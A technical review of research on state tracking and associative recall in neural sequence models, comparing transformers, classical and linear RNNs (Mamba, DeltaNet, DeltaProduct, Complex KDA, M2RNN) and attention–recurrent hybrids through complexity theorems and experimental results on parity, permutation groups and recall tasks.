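Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much training data a six-layer transformer, a one-layer LSTM and a one-layer linear RNN each need. For each task, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 training runs succeeded on new lists of the same lengths. The table shows how many lists each network needed to learn addition modulo 5 in the tagging setup.

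| Longest list | 5 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one length only | 528 | 9,200 | 20,800 |
| Transformer, mixed lengths | 671 | 2 million | Not learned |
| LSTM, mixed lengths | 153 | 80 | 47 |

Longer lists helped the LSTM, since each one contains more examples of the same step. The transformer could learn lists of exactly 20 numbers from 9,200 examples, but it needed about 200 times as many to learn all lengths up to 20 together.

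Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this directly by adding up the data that separate networks needed to learn one length each, then dividing the total by the data that one network needed to learn all the lengths. A ratio above 1 means that practice at one length helps with the others. The ratio was far above 1 for both recurrent networks in the tagging setup. For the transformer, it was about 1 or lower in every setup. It was 0.28 when the transformer wrote out the intermediate sums after the list, which means that a single network needed more than three times as much data as all the separate networks combined. The pattern was the same for S5.

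Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to an "induction bias", by analogy with proof by induction. A recurrent network has access only to its hidden state, so it has to apply each update as it arrives and can use the same step every time. A transformer can go back to the whole list at every position, so it has no built-in bias towards learning a reusable step. On lists twice as long as those in training, the transformers were at or near chance in every setup. The LSTM got at least 98% of the way from chance to a perfect score when trained on tagging with lists of mixed lengths.

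### Limits of the architecture and limits of training

The bound on fixed depth cannot explain most of these failures. Addition modulo 5 takes one round of counting and A4 takes two, so a four-layer transformer can do both at lengths of around 100 if its feed-forward networks are wide enough to store the counts, but the trained models did not learn those solutions.

On A5, where the bound does apply, the results look more like a limit of the architecture. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 permutations and recorded the furthest position at which each network was still at least 95% accurate. They varied the number of layers from 6 to 24 at a fixed width, and then the width from 128 to 1,024 with six layers. The best runs fit two formulas, where $d$ is the number of layers, $w$ the width and $n$ the number of updates:

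$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7.$$

Doubling the list length requires about five more layers, and 24 layers are enough for roughly 310 updates. Doubling the width adds only about seven updates. If the width formula held that far, a six-layer network would need a width of about 700 trillion to match the 24-layer one.

The theory predicts this growth for a non-solvable group, but the experiment had no solvable group for comparison. The solvable group in the 2024 experiments also needed more layers for longer lists, so growing depth alone doesn't show that the architecture is the cause.

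None of these theorems gives the longest list a transformer with a given number of layers can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that 32 layers are enough for 64 updates, and their formula for trained networks, extended beyond the depths they tested, suggests about 1,000. Liu and colleagues' 13-layer networks composed 100 permutations of five objects with 99.3% accuracy. If a 32-layer language model fails on a list of 100 permutations, having too few layers is probably not the reason.

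## Which recurrent networks can track state?

A recurrent network does not need more layers for a longer list, because it applies each update as it arrives. Merrill and colleagues show that one layer of a classical RNN is enough for any finite automaton, using a textbook construction with one unit for every pair of a state and an input. For the five cups and ten swaps, that makes 120 × 10 = 1,200 units. For example, the unit for the order C B A D E and the swap of positions 3 and 5 receives 1 if the previous step left the cups in that order and another 1 if the current input is that swap. It switches on if the total is above 1.5. Exactly one unit is on after each input, and that unit determines the new order.

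The threshold combines the two conditions and corrects small errors, since totals of 1.9 and 2.1 both count as 2. A linear RNN drops the threshold so that it can use the associative scan, and the states it can still track depend on which matrices its updates may use.

### Why S4 and Mamba share the transformer's limit

S4 and Mamba are state-space models, linear RNNs whose design comes from the mathematics of systems that change continuously over time. They looked like natural candidates for state tracking because they carry a hidden state. Merrill and colleagues proved that they are confined to TC0 all the same. Three steps of a linear RNN, written out, are enough to see why:

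$$h_3 = A_3A_2A_1h_0 + A_3A_2b_1 + A_3b_2 + b_3.$$

Threshold circuits can add up a long row of such terms in constant depth, so the only possible difficulty is the products of matrices. In S4 the matrix is the same at every step. The products are therefore powers of one matrix, which constant-depth circuits can compute. In Mamba the matrix depends on the input, but it is diagonal, meaning that all entries off the main diagonal are zero. Multiplying diagonal matrices means multiplying ordinary numbers, entry by entry. Logarithms turn such a product into a sum, and its sign depends only on whether the number of negative factors is odd or even. One layer of either kind fits into TC0, and so does any fixed stack of them. (The proof assumes numbers with about $\log n$ bits, like the proof for transformers.)

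A diagonal matrix multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own factor, so it cannot move a number from position 1 to position 3. Diagonal matrices also commute, so their product is the same in any order. The order of the updates therefore affects the hidden state only through the added terms $b$. This lets the network overwrite a variable, by multiplying the old value by zero and adding the new one, but not swap two stored values.

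Merrill and colleagues then trained networks on A5, A4 × Z5 and Z60, the three groups of 60 elements described earlier. For each sequence length, they recorded the fewest layers a network needed to get more than 90% of test sequences entirely right. A classical RNN needed one layer for every group and every length they tried. S4, Mamba and the transformer needed more layers as the A5 and A4 × Z5 sequences grew. At any length, the transformer needed at least as many layers as S4 or Mamba, and often more, so the recurrent design helped a little. Each network was trained and tested on sequences of the same length, so the experiment tested what an architecture can fit, not length generalisation.

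A fifth architecture in the experiment, IDS4 (for "input-dependent S4"), is a linear RNN with an unrestricted matrix whose entries can all depend on the input. With one layer, it matched the classical RNN. This was the first sign that linearity itself does not prevent an RNN from tracking state. However, a full matrix requires a lot of computation, and long products of unrestricted matrices can shrink toward zero or grow very large during training. Most later work has looked for matrices that need less computation but can still perform a swap.

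### What extra layers buy

Adding layers to a network of commuting updates reduces its errors. Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* using Lie theory, the mathematics of continuous transformations such as rotations. Its basic measure is the commutator $AB - BA$, which is zero when the order of two updates doesn't matter and grows as the order matters more. They prove that a single layer with commuting matrices must make an error on some inputs, and that this error scales with the size of the commutators in the task.

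Each further layer can use what the layers below have worked out, much as the second round of counting for three cups used the number of swaps from the first. For a task that no fixed number of layers solves exactly, Heo and colleagues show that the error of a suitable $k$-layer network over a short stretch of input scales with $\epsilon^{2^k}$, where $\epsilon$ is the combined size of the updates in that stretch and is below 1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, $\epsilon^{2^k}$ is 0.25 with one layer, 0.06 with two, 0.004 with three and 0.000015 with four. Over a long list, the errors of the separate stretches can add up.

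They also prove that $\log_2 T + 1$ layers are enough for any word problem on lists of up to $T$ updates, so eight layers are enough for 128 updates. However, the size of the hidden state grows in the worst case like $n^T/T$ for $n$ possible inputs, which has more than 200 digits for 60 inputs and 128 updates. The theorem explains why depth helps, but the network it describes is too large to build.

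Their trained networks soon stopped following the formula. They tested Mamba on A5, using a version whose diagonal entries may be negative, and measured the longest sequence length at which it got more than 90% of sequences right. This was 35 updates with five layers and 36 with eight. The formula guarantees a solution for 16 updates at five layers and 128 at eight, so the five-layer network exceeded its guarantee but the eight-layer network fell far short. Heo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to training difficulties that they could not explain.

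### Flipping instead of averaging

The cheapest way to make a linear RNN swap two values turned out to be a factor of two. The architecture in question is DeltaNet, whose hidden state is a matrix that works like a table with keys and values. At each step the network computes from the input a key $k$ (a vector of length 1), a value $v$ and a strength $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and updates the table by

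$$H_t = (I - \beta kk^\top)H_{t-1} + \beta kv^\top.$$

The matrix $I$ leaves the table unchanged, the term $-\beta kk^\top$ erases a fraction $\beta$ of what the table stores under the key $k$, and the last term writes the new value there. Gated DeltaNet (GDN), which Olmo Hybrid and several other recent language models use, also multiplies the old table by a decay factor.

Take $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and no new value. Then

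$$I - kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With full strength, $\beta = 1$, the update replaces both entries of $(a, b)$ with their average, $(a+b)/2$, so their original order is lost. With $\beta = 2$, the update returns $(b, a)$. For the five cups, a key with $1/\sqrt{2}$ in position 1, $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in position 3 and zeros elsewhere then swaps those two cups and leaves the others alone.

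Grazzi and colleagues therefore let $\beta$ run from 0 to 2. An update multiplies the hidden state's component along $k$ by $1 - \beta$, an eigenvalue of the update matrix. Under the old range, this eigenvalue ran from 0 to 1, so an update could keep the component or erase it. The new range extends the eigenvalue down to −1, which flips the component's sign. No eigenvalue exceeds 1 in size, so the hidden state cannot blow up, and the change adds no computation. They also let Mamba's diagonal entries run from −1 to 1.

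Parity shows the difference with a single number as the hidden state. Suppose the input is all 1s, and each 1 triggers the update $h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + 1$, starting from $h_0 = 0$.

| Number of ones so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.5$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.9375 |
| $a = 1$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| $a = -1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With $a = 0.5$ the values approach 2, and eventually the difference between an odd and an even count falls below numerical precision. With $a = 1$ the network keeps a running count, which needs more and more digits, and a later layer must work out whether the count is odd or even. Only $a = -1$ gives the two alternating states that parity requires. Grazzi and colleagues proved more generally that a linear RNN with finite precision and finitely many layers can solve parity at every length only if some update matrix has a negative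 or non-real eigenvalue.

In their experiments, both architectures went from guessing to perfect parity scores, even on lists several times longer than those in training. On modular arithmetic, where 0 stands for guessing and 1 for a perfect score, DeltaNet rose from 0.31 to 0.97 and Mamba only from 0.10 to 0.24. Mamba's smaller gain matches a theoretical limit of diagonal matrices. Negative entries let a diagonal matrix flip a sign, which is enough to track one bit, but counting modulo 3 requires cycling through three states. Repeatedly applying a real diagonal matrix can only settle into one value or alternate between two. Mamba with negative entries is still diagonal, so it also remains in TC0.

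On S5, the results depended on which rearrangements the models received as input. When every input was a single swap or no change, DeltaNet with the extended range learned the task fully with one layer, while the original version with five layers worked only on sequences slightly longer than those it was trained on. When the inputs could be any of the 120 rearrangements, no model got a whole sequence right even at length 30.

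### A complication from rounding

The proof about parity assumes exact multiplication, but real hardware rounds. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that recurrent models with only non-negative eigenvalues succeeded on tasks over solvable groups, which Grazzi and colleagues' theorem had seemed to exclude. To explain this, the paper constructs a Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues that recognises strings of even length when numbers are stored as multiples of 1/25. Rounding after a multiplication is a non-linear step, and the construction uses it to move the hidden state through a cycle that would be impossible in exact arithmetic.

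Negative eigenvalues are therefore necessary for parity in the idealised network, but not in some networks that run on a computer. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The construction proves that suitable parameters exist at one particular precision. It does not show that the successful trained models work this way, and a solution that depends on exactly how numbers are rounded might fail in a different number format. As a design rule, the wider eigenvalue range still has an advantage because it makes the flip directly available.

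### More than one swap per update

Arbitrary permutations defeated DeltaNet for a simple reason. Moving every cup one place to the right, with the last going to the front, turns A B C D E into E A B C D. One way is to swap positions 4 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2:

Four swaps of neighboring items move E from last place to first: A B C D E → A B C E D → A B E C D → A E B C D → E A B C D.

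Three swaps aren't enough. The five cups start as five separate loops of one cup each and end as a single loop of five. Each swap either joins two loops or splits one, so it reduces the number of loops by at most one, and going from five loops to one takes at least four swaps. In general, a permutation that moves $k$ objects needs at most $k - 1$ swaps.

DeltaProduct, which Siems, Grazzi and others introduced in 2025, applies several DeltaNet matrices per input. With four, one layer can perform any rearrangement of five objects in one step. The computation needed to apply the update grows in proportion to the number of matrices.

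A network can also spread the work over time, for example by reading the updates in blocks of four. The product of the four updates is one rearrangement, which takes at most four swaps, so the network can make one swap at each step while it reads the next block. It has to track its position in the block, store the last few updates, and correct its answer for the swaps it hasn't made yet. *Complex KDA* (2026) describes this construction, which takes four layers of Gated DeltaNet.

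The same paper changes the gate instead of adding factors. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the developers of the Kimi models, gives each row of the table its own decay factor, while Gated DeltaNet uses one factor for all rows. In KDA these factors lie between 0 and 1. Complex KDA lets them go down to −1 and lets $\beta$ go up to 2. A factor of −1 on one row is a reflection, $\beta = 2$ is another, and two successive reflections make a rotation. In two dimensions, flipping the first coordinate takes $(x, y)$ to $(-x, y)$. Applying $I - 2kk^\top$ with $k = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ then gives $(-y, x)$, a quarter turn. Other keys give other angles. The name comes from the complex eigenvalues that rotations have. A gate with a single factor cannot do this, because a common factor only rescales the whole table.

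Rotations are useful because small groups can often be pictured as the symmetries of a flat shape or a solid. If three cups sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, their six rearrangements are the triangle's three rotations and three reflections. A5 is the group of rotations of a dodecahedron, and any rotation in space is a product of two reflections. The table shows how many layers are enough for each group when the input can be any of its elements, according to *Complex KDA*. The Gated DeltaNet in the table is the version with $\beta$ up to 2.

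| Architecture | Parity | S3 | S4 and A5 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DeltaProduct, two factors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeltaProduct, four factors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complex KDA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The trick with rotations does not work for S5. The paper proves that neither Complex KDA nor DeltaProduct with up to three factors can track S5 in one layer if the updates never stretch the hidden state and the state takes only finitely many values.

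Trained networks did worse than the table shows is possible. The researchers trained one-layer networks on lists of up to 32 elements and took the best of three runs. On S3, Complex KDA stayed accurate well beyond that length, but on S4 its accuracy declined on long lists. Extending only one of the two ranges left the network at about one third accuracy on S3, the level reached by tracking only parity. On A5, ordinary training failed. The researchers got a working network only when they used a smaller model and started its parameters close to the solution they had worked out by hand.

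### Adding a reflection to Mamba-3

Mamba-3, a 2026 successor to Mamba, uses complex numbers, which let it rotate its state, but its updates still commute. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (Fujii and Yamakita, 2026) adds the term $-\beta kk^\top$ from DeltaNet to the update, again with $\beta$ between 0 and 2. The paper tests this on S5 with inputs that each swap two neighbouring positions, so one reflection per input is enough. At the training length of 64, one block of ordinary Mamba-3 gave the right final order 0.8% of the time, and four blocks gave it 53% of the time. One block with the added term gave the right order for every list.

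The results were different for longer lists. Mamba-3 rotates its hidden state by an amount that builds up with the inputs, and Fujii and Yamakita also tested a version without this rotation. The table shows the average accuracy of five runs, in percent. Guessing among the orders possible at that length gives 1.7%.

| Number of swaps | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
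| With the accumulating rotation | 100 | 99.8 | 82.7 | 55.3 | 19.6 | 3.2 |
| Without it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.5 | 67.3 |

The averages hide large differences between runs with the same architecture and training procedure. Without the rotation, at least one run was still perfect at 2,048 swaps and another was down to 4.5%.

Fujii and Yamakita also built a version of the shell game. A network receives the coordinates of five identical cups, is shown at the start where the ball is, and has to identify the cup holding it after a series of swaps with varying speeds and pauses. After training on at most 16 swaps, the extended Mamba-3 was always correct for up to 48 swaps and 88% accurate after 128. At 128 swaps, DeltaProduct with four factors was 22% accurate and Gated DeltaNet 24%, compared with 20% for guessing. Both of those can also represent swaps, so that ability cannot explain the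 gap, and Fujii and Yamakita did not isolate the cause. One of the three Gated DeltaNet runs never rose much above chance, which lowers its average. In an easier version with fixed timing, IDS4, the unrestricted linear RNN from 2024, had the lowest accuracy of the recurrent designs, at 28% even within the training range. It sometimes gave the wrong answer when there were no swaps, so its errors did not come only from composing them.

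### How errors grow

In all these experiments, networks that have a suitable matrix available and use it well at the training length drift away from the right answer past that length. Chung and colleagues explain this by how small errors behave. Let two numbers record which of two cups hides the ball, $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, and suppose the network's hidden state is slightly off, at $(0.9, 0.1)$. A swap gives $(0.1, 0.9)$, and another swap gives $(0.9, 0.1)$ again, so the error hasn't shrunk. A linear update that shrank it would also pull $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ towards each other, because it acts on the difference between a slightly wrong state and the correct one just as it acts on the difference between the two correct states. The threshold unit from the beginning of this section avoids this problem because it reacts differently depending on where the hidden state is.

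Each step of a trained network adds a little error. If the representations of two states are 1 apart and each step pushes the hidden state 0.001 in the same wrong direction, the nearest state is the wrong one after about 500 steps. On S3, Chung and colleagues measured the ratio of the typical error to the smallest distance between states. For linear networks, the point where this ratio passed one half was a good predictor of the longest list the network could handle (a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales). The actual failures came somewhat later, when the ratio was close to 1.

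The table covers seven of the thirteen architectures tested. It gives the length of the longest list on which each network reached at least 90% accuracy after training on lists of at most 60 updates. The tests stopped at 1,000 updates. The first number is for one layer and the second for two, and a dash means that the network did not learn the task even at the training lengths.

| Architecture | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | S3 |
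|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Mamba with negative entries | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| KDA | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Classical RNN with tanh | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

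The table shows the best results from a search over settings and three random starts, so a typical run would do worse. Parity looks easy for several linear designs because each flip also reverses the sign of the error, so errors in a constant direction tend to cancel. One layer of Mamba with negative entries handled 100 updates on S3, although in theory a single layer with a diagonal matrix cannot track sequences of unlimited length in a group where order matters. A model can therefore score well at a few hundred updates using a method that must fail on longer sequences.

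To observe the correction, Chung and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state at step 20. In the classical RNN, the disturbance shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. It also shrank in the Mamba variants, but only because everything in their hidden states fades, including the differences between the states. Replacing tanh with other functions that act on single numbers or small groups of numbers worked equally well on S3. Rescaling the whole hidden state to a standard size, which is also a non-linear step, did not work as well.

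One result fits this account less well. A two-layer linear RNN with an unrestricted fixed matrix and an input-controlled gate reached 1,000 updates on S3, even though it magnifies errors and cannot correct them. It seems to have succeeded because it magnified the distances between states at a similar rate. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out error correction in linear networks but does not prevent them from lasting 1,000 steps.

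### Bringing the non-linearity back

If the correction of errors needs an update that depends on the hidden state, the classical design deserves another look, and Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, give it one. They argue that older non-linear RNNs did badly as language models mainly because their hidden state was a single vector and so held too little. Their network keeps a matrix, as DeltaNet does, but passes it through tanh:

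$$Z_t = \tanh(H_{t-1}W + k_tv_t^\top), \qquad H_t = f_tH_{t-1} + (1 - f_t)Z_t,$$

where $W$ is a fixed learned matrix and the gate $f_t$, a number between 0 and 1, decides how much of the old matrix to keep.

They trained it on S3 with lists of 128 elements. Both it and a GRU were still at least 99.5% accurate on lists of 512. Gated DeltaProduct with two factors, which can represent S3 exactly, was nearly perfect up to length 256, then became less accurate. Gated DeltaNet did not learn the task, although its eigenvalues could be negative. The test covers only permutations of three items and lists up to four times the training length, so it gives little evidence about S5.

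The tanh rules out the associative scan, so the layer has the old drawback of computing its hidden states one after another. Mishra and colleagues doubt that solving for all the hidden states at once, as Danieli and colleagues do, would be more efficient here, because that method needs a lot of memory and an unknown number of iterations. To limit the slowdown, they replaced only one recurrent layer with theirs in a hybrid model of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, and training ran at most 6% slower.

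## Why are models that are good at recall poor at state tracking, and can one model do both?

A recurrent network can follow five cups through any number of swaps because it keeps only their current order and discards the rest. This becomes a handicap when a later question is about something it discarded. Suppose a text lists pairs such as "cherry = steel" and "mango = wood", and thousands of words later the model must give the value of mango. Returning the value that appeared earlier with a given key is called associative recall, or recall, and attention does it easily.

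### What a fixed hidden state has to forget

The simplest recall task uses a program instead of natural language. The program defines a list of $m$ bits and sets `a = 36`, and the model must give the value of `bits[a]`. The keys are the positions in the list, and the values are the bits.

A recurrent network reads the whole list before it reaches the question, so its hidden state has to preserve every bit. With a list of three bits and a hidden state of two bits, there are eight possible lists but only four possible hidden states, so at least two lists, say 0 0 0 and 0 1 0, leave the network in the same state. If the question then asks for the middle bit, the network gives the same answer for both lists and is wrong for one of them. In general, if a list has $m$ bits and the hidden state has $s < m$ bits, there are more possible lists ($2^m$) than hidden states ($2^s$), so some lists must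 share a state. Any two lists that share a state differ at some position, and a question could ask about that position.

*RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2025) proves that no recurrent network, linear or not, can solve the task if its memory grows more slowly than the list. Writing intermediate text doesn't help, because the network has to compute that text from the same hidden state.

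The argument depends on the question coming last. If the program set `a = 36` first, the network would only have to count to 36 and keep one bit.

Tasks that don't look like lookups can also require recall. Wen and colleagues use the task of deciding whether a network of points and links is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. Suppose every point links to one of two hubs, and the last link in the text joins two neighbouring points. If those points belong to different hubs, the new link connects the two halves and the result is a tree. If they belong to the same hub, the link closes a loop and the result is not a tree. Because this link comes last, the model must remember the hub of every point.

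Attention avoids the problem by storing a key and a value for every token, so the memory it needs grows with the text. In the Olmo Hybrid paper, Merrill and colleagues report that an attention layer in the Olmo 3 configuration needs 128 MiB at 32,000 tokens, even with groups of heads sharing their keys and values, while a Gated DeltaNet layer needs 1.05 MiB at any length.

| | Recall one of $m$ items | Compose $n$ rearrangements of five objects |
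|---|---|---|
| Attention | Fixed number of layers, memory grows with $m$ | Number of layers grows with $\log n$ |
| Recurrent layers that can swap | Hidden state must grow with $m$ | Fixed number of layers and fixed hidden state |

The limit on recurrent networks follows from a counting argument alone, but the limit on transformers depends on the unproven assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

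### How much recall matters in real text

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, then a leading attention-free alternative. The best attention-free models trailed the attention models by up to 2.1 points of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Recall of things mentioned earlier in the same text explained 82% of the gap. On predictions that required this recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat an attention-free one with 1.4 billion.

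In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its size, which no model with a fixed-size hidden state can do. They also found that pretrained transformers copy much better than pretrained models with a fixed-size state.

Wen and colleagues tested question answering with a transformer and two models distilled from it (trained to imitate it), a pure Mamba and a hybrid with four attention layers. Each question came with two to eight paragraphs, two of which held the answer. When the paragraphs were in random order, Mamba's accuracy dropped most as their number grew, and the hybrid did much better. Length alone doesn't explain Mamba's decline, because all three models were stable when the two useful paragraphs always came last, however many others came before them.

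### Shuffled pointers

A network with both kinds of layer should be able to do both tasks separately. Merrill and colleagues ask for more, with a task they call state-based recall. Its input is a list of bits, five pointers into the list, and a series of swaps of the pointers. The answer is the bit at which one of the pointers ends up. In code:

```
bits = [0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1]
a, b, c, d, e = 6, 2, 0, 4, 3
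a, c = c, a
c, e = e, c
b, d = d, b
print(bits[e])
```

A model can get the answer by tracking the pointers and looking up a bit at the end, or by looking up all five bits at the start and tracking those.

| | Pointers a b c d e | Bits a b c d e |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 2 0 4 3 | 1 1 0 1 0 |
| After swapping a and c | 0 2 6 4 3 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| After swapping c and e | 0 2 3 4 6 | 0 1 0 1 1 |
| After swapping b and d | 0 4 3 2 6 | 0 1 0 1 1 |

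In the middle column, e ends at 6, and `bits[6]` is 1. In the right-hand column, e ends at 1 directly.

Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can follow either route with only one change of layer type. If the recurrent layers come first, Gated DeltaNet applies the swaps to the pointers, using the swap matrix from the previous section. An attention layer then turns the final pointer into a query. Every position in the list has a key of length 1 that encodes its number, and the match is strongest where the two numbers agree, so attention returns that bit. If attention comes first, five heads fetch the five bits and Gated DeltaNet swaps those. (The proof for this order is slightly narrower, because the pointers must be written in unary, with 6 as six marks.)

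Neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can solve the task at every length. For transformers, suppose the first bit in the list is 1, all others are 0, and the five pointers start at the first five positions. The answer is then 1 exactly when the chosen pointer ends at the first position, which is the hard problem of following one cup through a series of swaps. For recurrent networks, the hard case is the task without swaps, which is plain recall. The proof makes the usual assumption that each network has only about $\log n$ bits of precision.

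A second theorem shows that the hybrid can solve every problem in NC1 if it can append blank tokens to its input as extra room for computation. The attention layers translate the problem into a long list of swaps, as Barrington's theorem permits, and the recurrent layers multiply the swaps together. A transformer with the same blank tokens stays within TC0.

### What small networks learned

Merrill and colleagues trained four-layer networks on all three tasks, written as Python code, in the next-token setup. The hybrid had three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. They also trained versions without negative eigenvalues, whose updates cannot perform a swap. The table shows the percentage of 256 new programs that each network's best run answered correctly. Guessing gives 20% on state tracking and 50% on the other two tasks.

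| Task | Transformer | Linear RNN | Hybrid | Linear RNN, no negative eigenvalues | Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 4 updates | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| State tracking, 64 updates | 20 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 96 |
| State tracking, 128 updates | 23 | 100 | 100 | 22 | 36 |
| Recall, 32 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall, 128 bits | 96 | 68 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
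| State-based recall, 32 bits and swaps | 74 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 69 |
| State-based recall, 128 bits and swaps | 54 | 64 | 100 | 57 | 57 |

The results match the theory's prediction, and the ablation is convincing. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid still has perfect recall but scores 57% on the longest state-based recall problems, barely above guessing. Attention alone did not make up for the missing swaps. It seems to have helped up to a point, since this hybrid still got 96% on programs with 64 updates, the longest in its training, before dropping to 36% on programs with 128.

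However, the theorems do not explain why the transformer and the linear RNN failed. Sequences of four swaps of five objects are few enough to memorise, but the transformer got only half the answers right after four updates and never learned the task in its 20,000 training steps. The linear RNN had more than enough room for the 128 bits it had trouble with, since each of its layers has four heads of dimension 64 and holds at least 16,384 numbers.

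### When attention takes over

A hybrid that can represent both recall and state tracking may still not learn both. In *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on lists of up to 25 key-value pairs to give the sum of all the values modulo 10 (a simple form of state tracking) and the value stored with one key.

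An LSTM did poorly on recall, as expected. The surprising result came from training on the sum alone. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing gives 10%.

| Length | 25 | 30 | 35 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM followed by attention | 100 | 63 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attention followed by LSTM | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Transformer | 98 | 51 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

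The LSTM alone solves the task at every length, but it loses that ability when attention layers are added. In principle, those layers only had to pass the LSTM's result along, but training found a shortcut that works only on lists of up to 25 values. The model may have memorised the remainder for each total that occurs at those lengths, as the parity networks in an earlier section seemed to do.

To fix this, Phan and colleagues switch off the attention layers for the first 1,500 rounds of training, until the LSTM has learned to keep the running sum, and then train everything together. Hybrids trained this way solved more than 90% of the combined problems on lists three times as long as those in training. They did worse at length 100, where attention spreads its weight over more tokens and the lookup becomes less sharp.

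The hybrids in the Olmo Hybrid experiments didn't need that delay. I suspect the task explains the difference, since a transformer quickly learns to add up 25 numbers but finds no easy shortcut for swaps, which leaves the recurrent layers to learn them.

 

The effect of attention on state tracking also depends on which layer it is in. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained three-layer recurrent networks to add lists of up to 40 numbers modulo 5, then tested them on lists of 80. Each layer could also attend to the last five positions. Widening that window to 40 in the lowest layer reduced accuracy from 71% to 19%, about the level of guessing, while the same change in the top layer did no harm.

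### When hybrids beat both parents

*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a small piece of information from anywhere in the text determines what the network must look up. In selective copying, the network must copy the token at a certain distance from the end of the text, and the latest number in the text gives that distance. A recurrent layer can keep track of the latest number, and an attention layer can use it to retrieve the token.

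In their experiments, hybrids with about 2,000 parameters were always right, while pure models with six times as many parameters reached about 90% accuracy. Hybrids that applied attention first did no better than the pure models. Either order works in state-based recall because five lookups cover every pointer, but in this task a network that applies attention first would have to fetch a token for every possible distance.

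Their proof against transformers covers only attention with a limited window. It does not apply to a transformer that can read the whole text, though such a transformer uses more memory, as described above.

Hybrids show a similar advantage in larger networks, though not on every task. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) compared models of about 150 million parameters. When the task was to produce the three tokens that followed a given pair, hybrids learned from less data than transformers and were nearly perfect on texts four times as long as those in training. Transformers were still better at finding the position of a given token.

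Released hybrids divide the work roughly as the theory suggests, with recurrent layers identifying what to look up and attention retrieving it. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models a dictionary of eight pairs and a question about one key. In the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, they took the output of the recurrent layers just before the attention layer that does the lookup, and moved it from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another. The model then answered with the first key's value in 97% to 99% of cases.

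This follows the recurrent-first route through state-based recall, but the model has no updates to track because the question names the key. The full task may be harder for Qwen3.5, whose Gated DeltaNet layers, as Merrill and colleagues note, lack the negative eigenvalues that their small hybrids depended on.

Recurrent layers can't replace attention layers when a task needs several lookups in a row, each depending on the last. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He et al., 2026) proves that $L+1$ attention layers are enough for a chain of $L$ such lookups, while a hybrid with $L-1$ attention layers fails even if $2^{3L^2}$ recurrent layers follow each one. With two lookups, for example, one attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers is not enough.

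However, the theorem holds only for extremely long texts. For two steps, the text must be longer than the network's size (heads times dimension times bits of precision) raised to the 1,024th power, which is $10^{1024}$ tokens even for a size of 10. The theorem therefore separates the architectures in principle but doesn't apply to any text a model will read.

### Strict limits and practical ones

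A Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid holds 552,960 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8.8 million bits, and identifying one token from the model's vocabulary takes about 17 bits. Even for a single layer, the counting argument therefore rules out perfect recall only for texts of more than about half a million random tokens.

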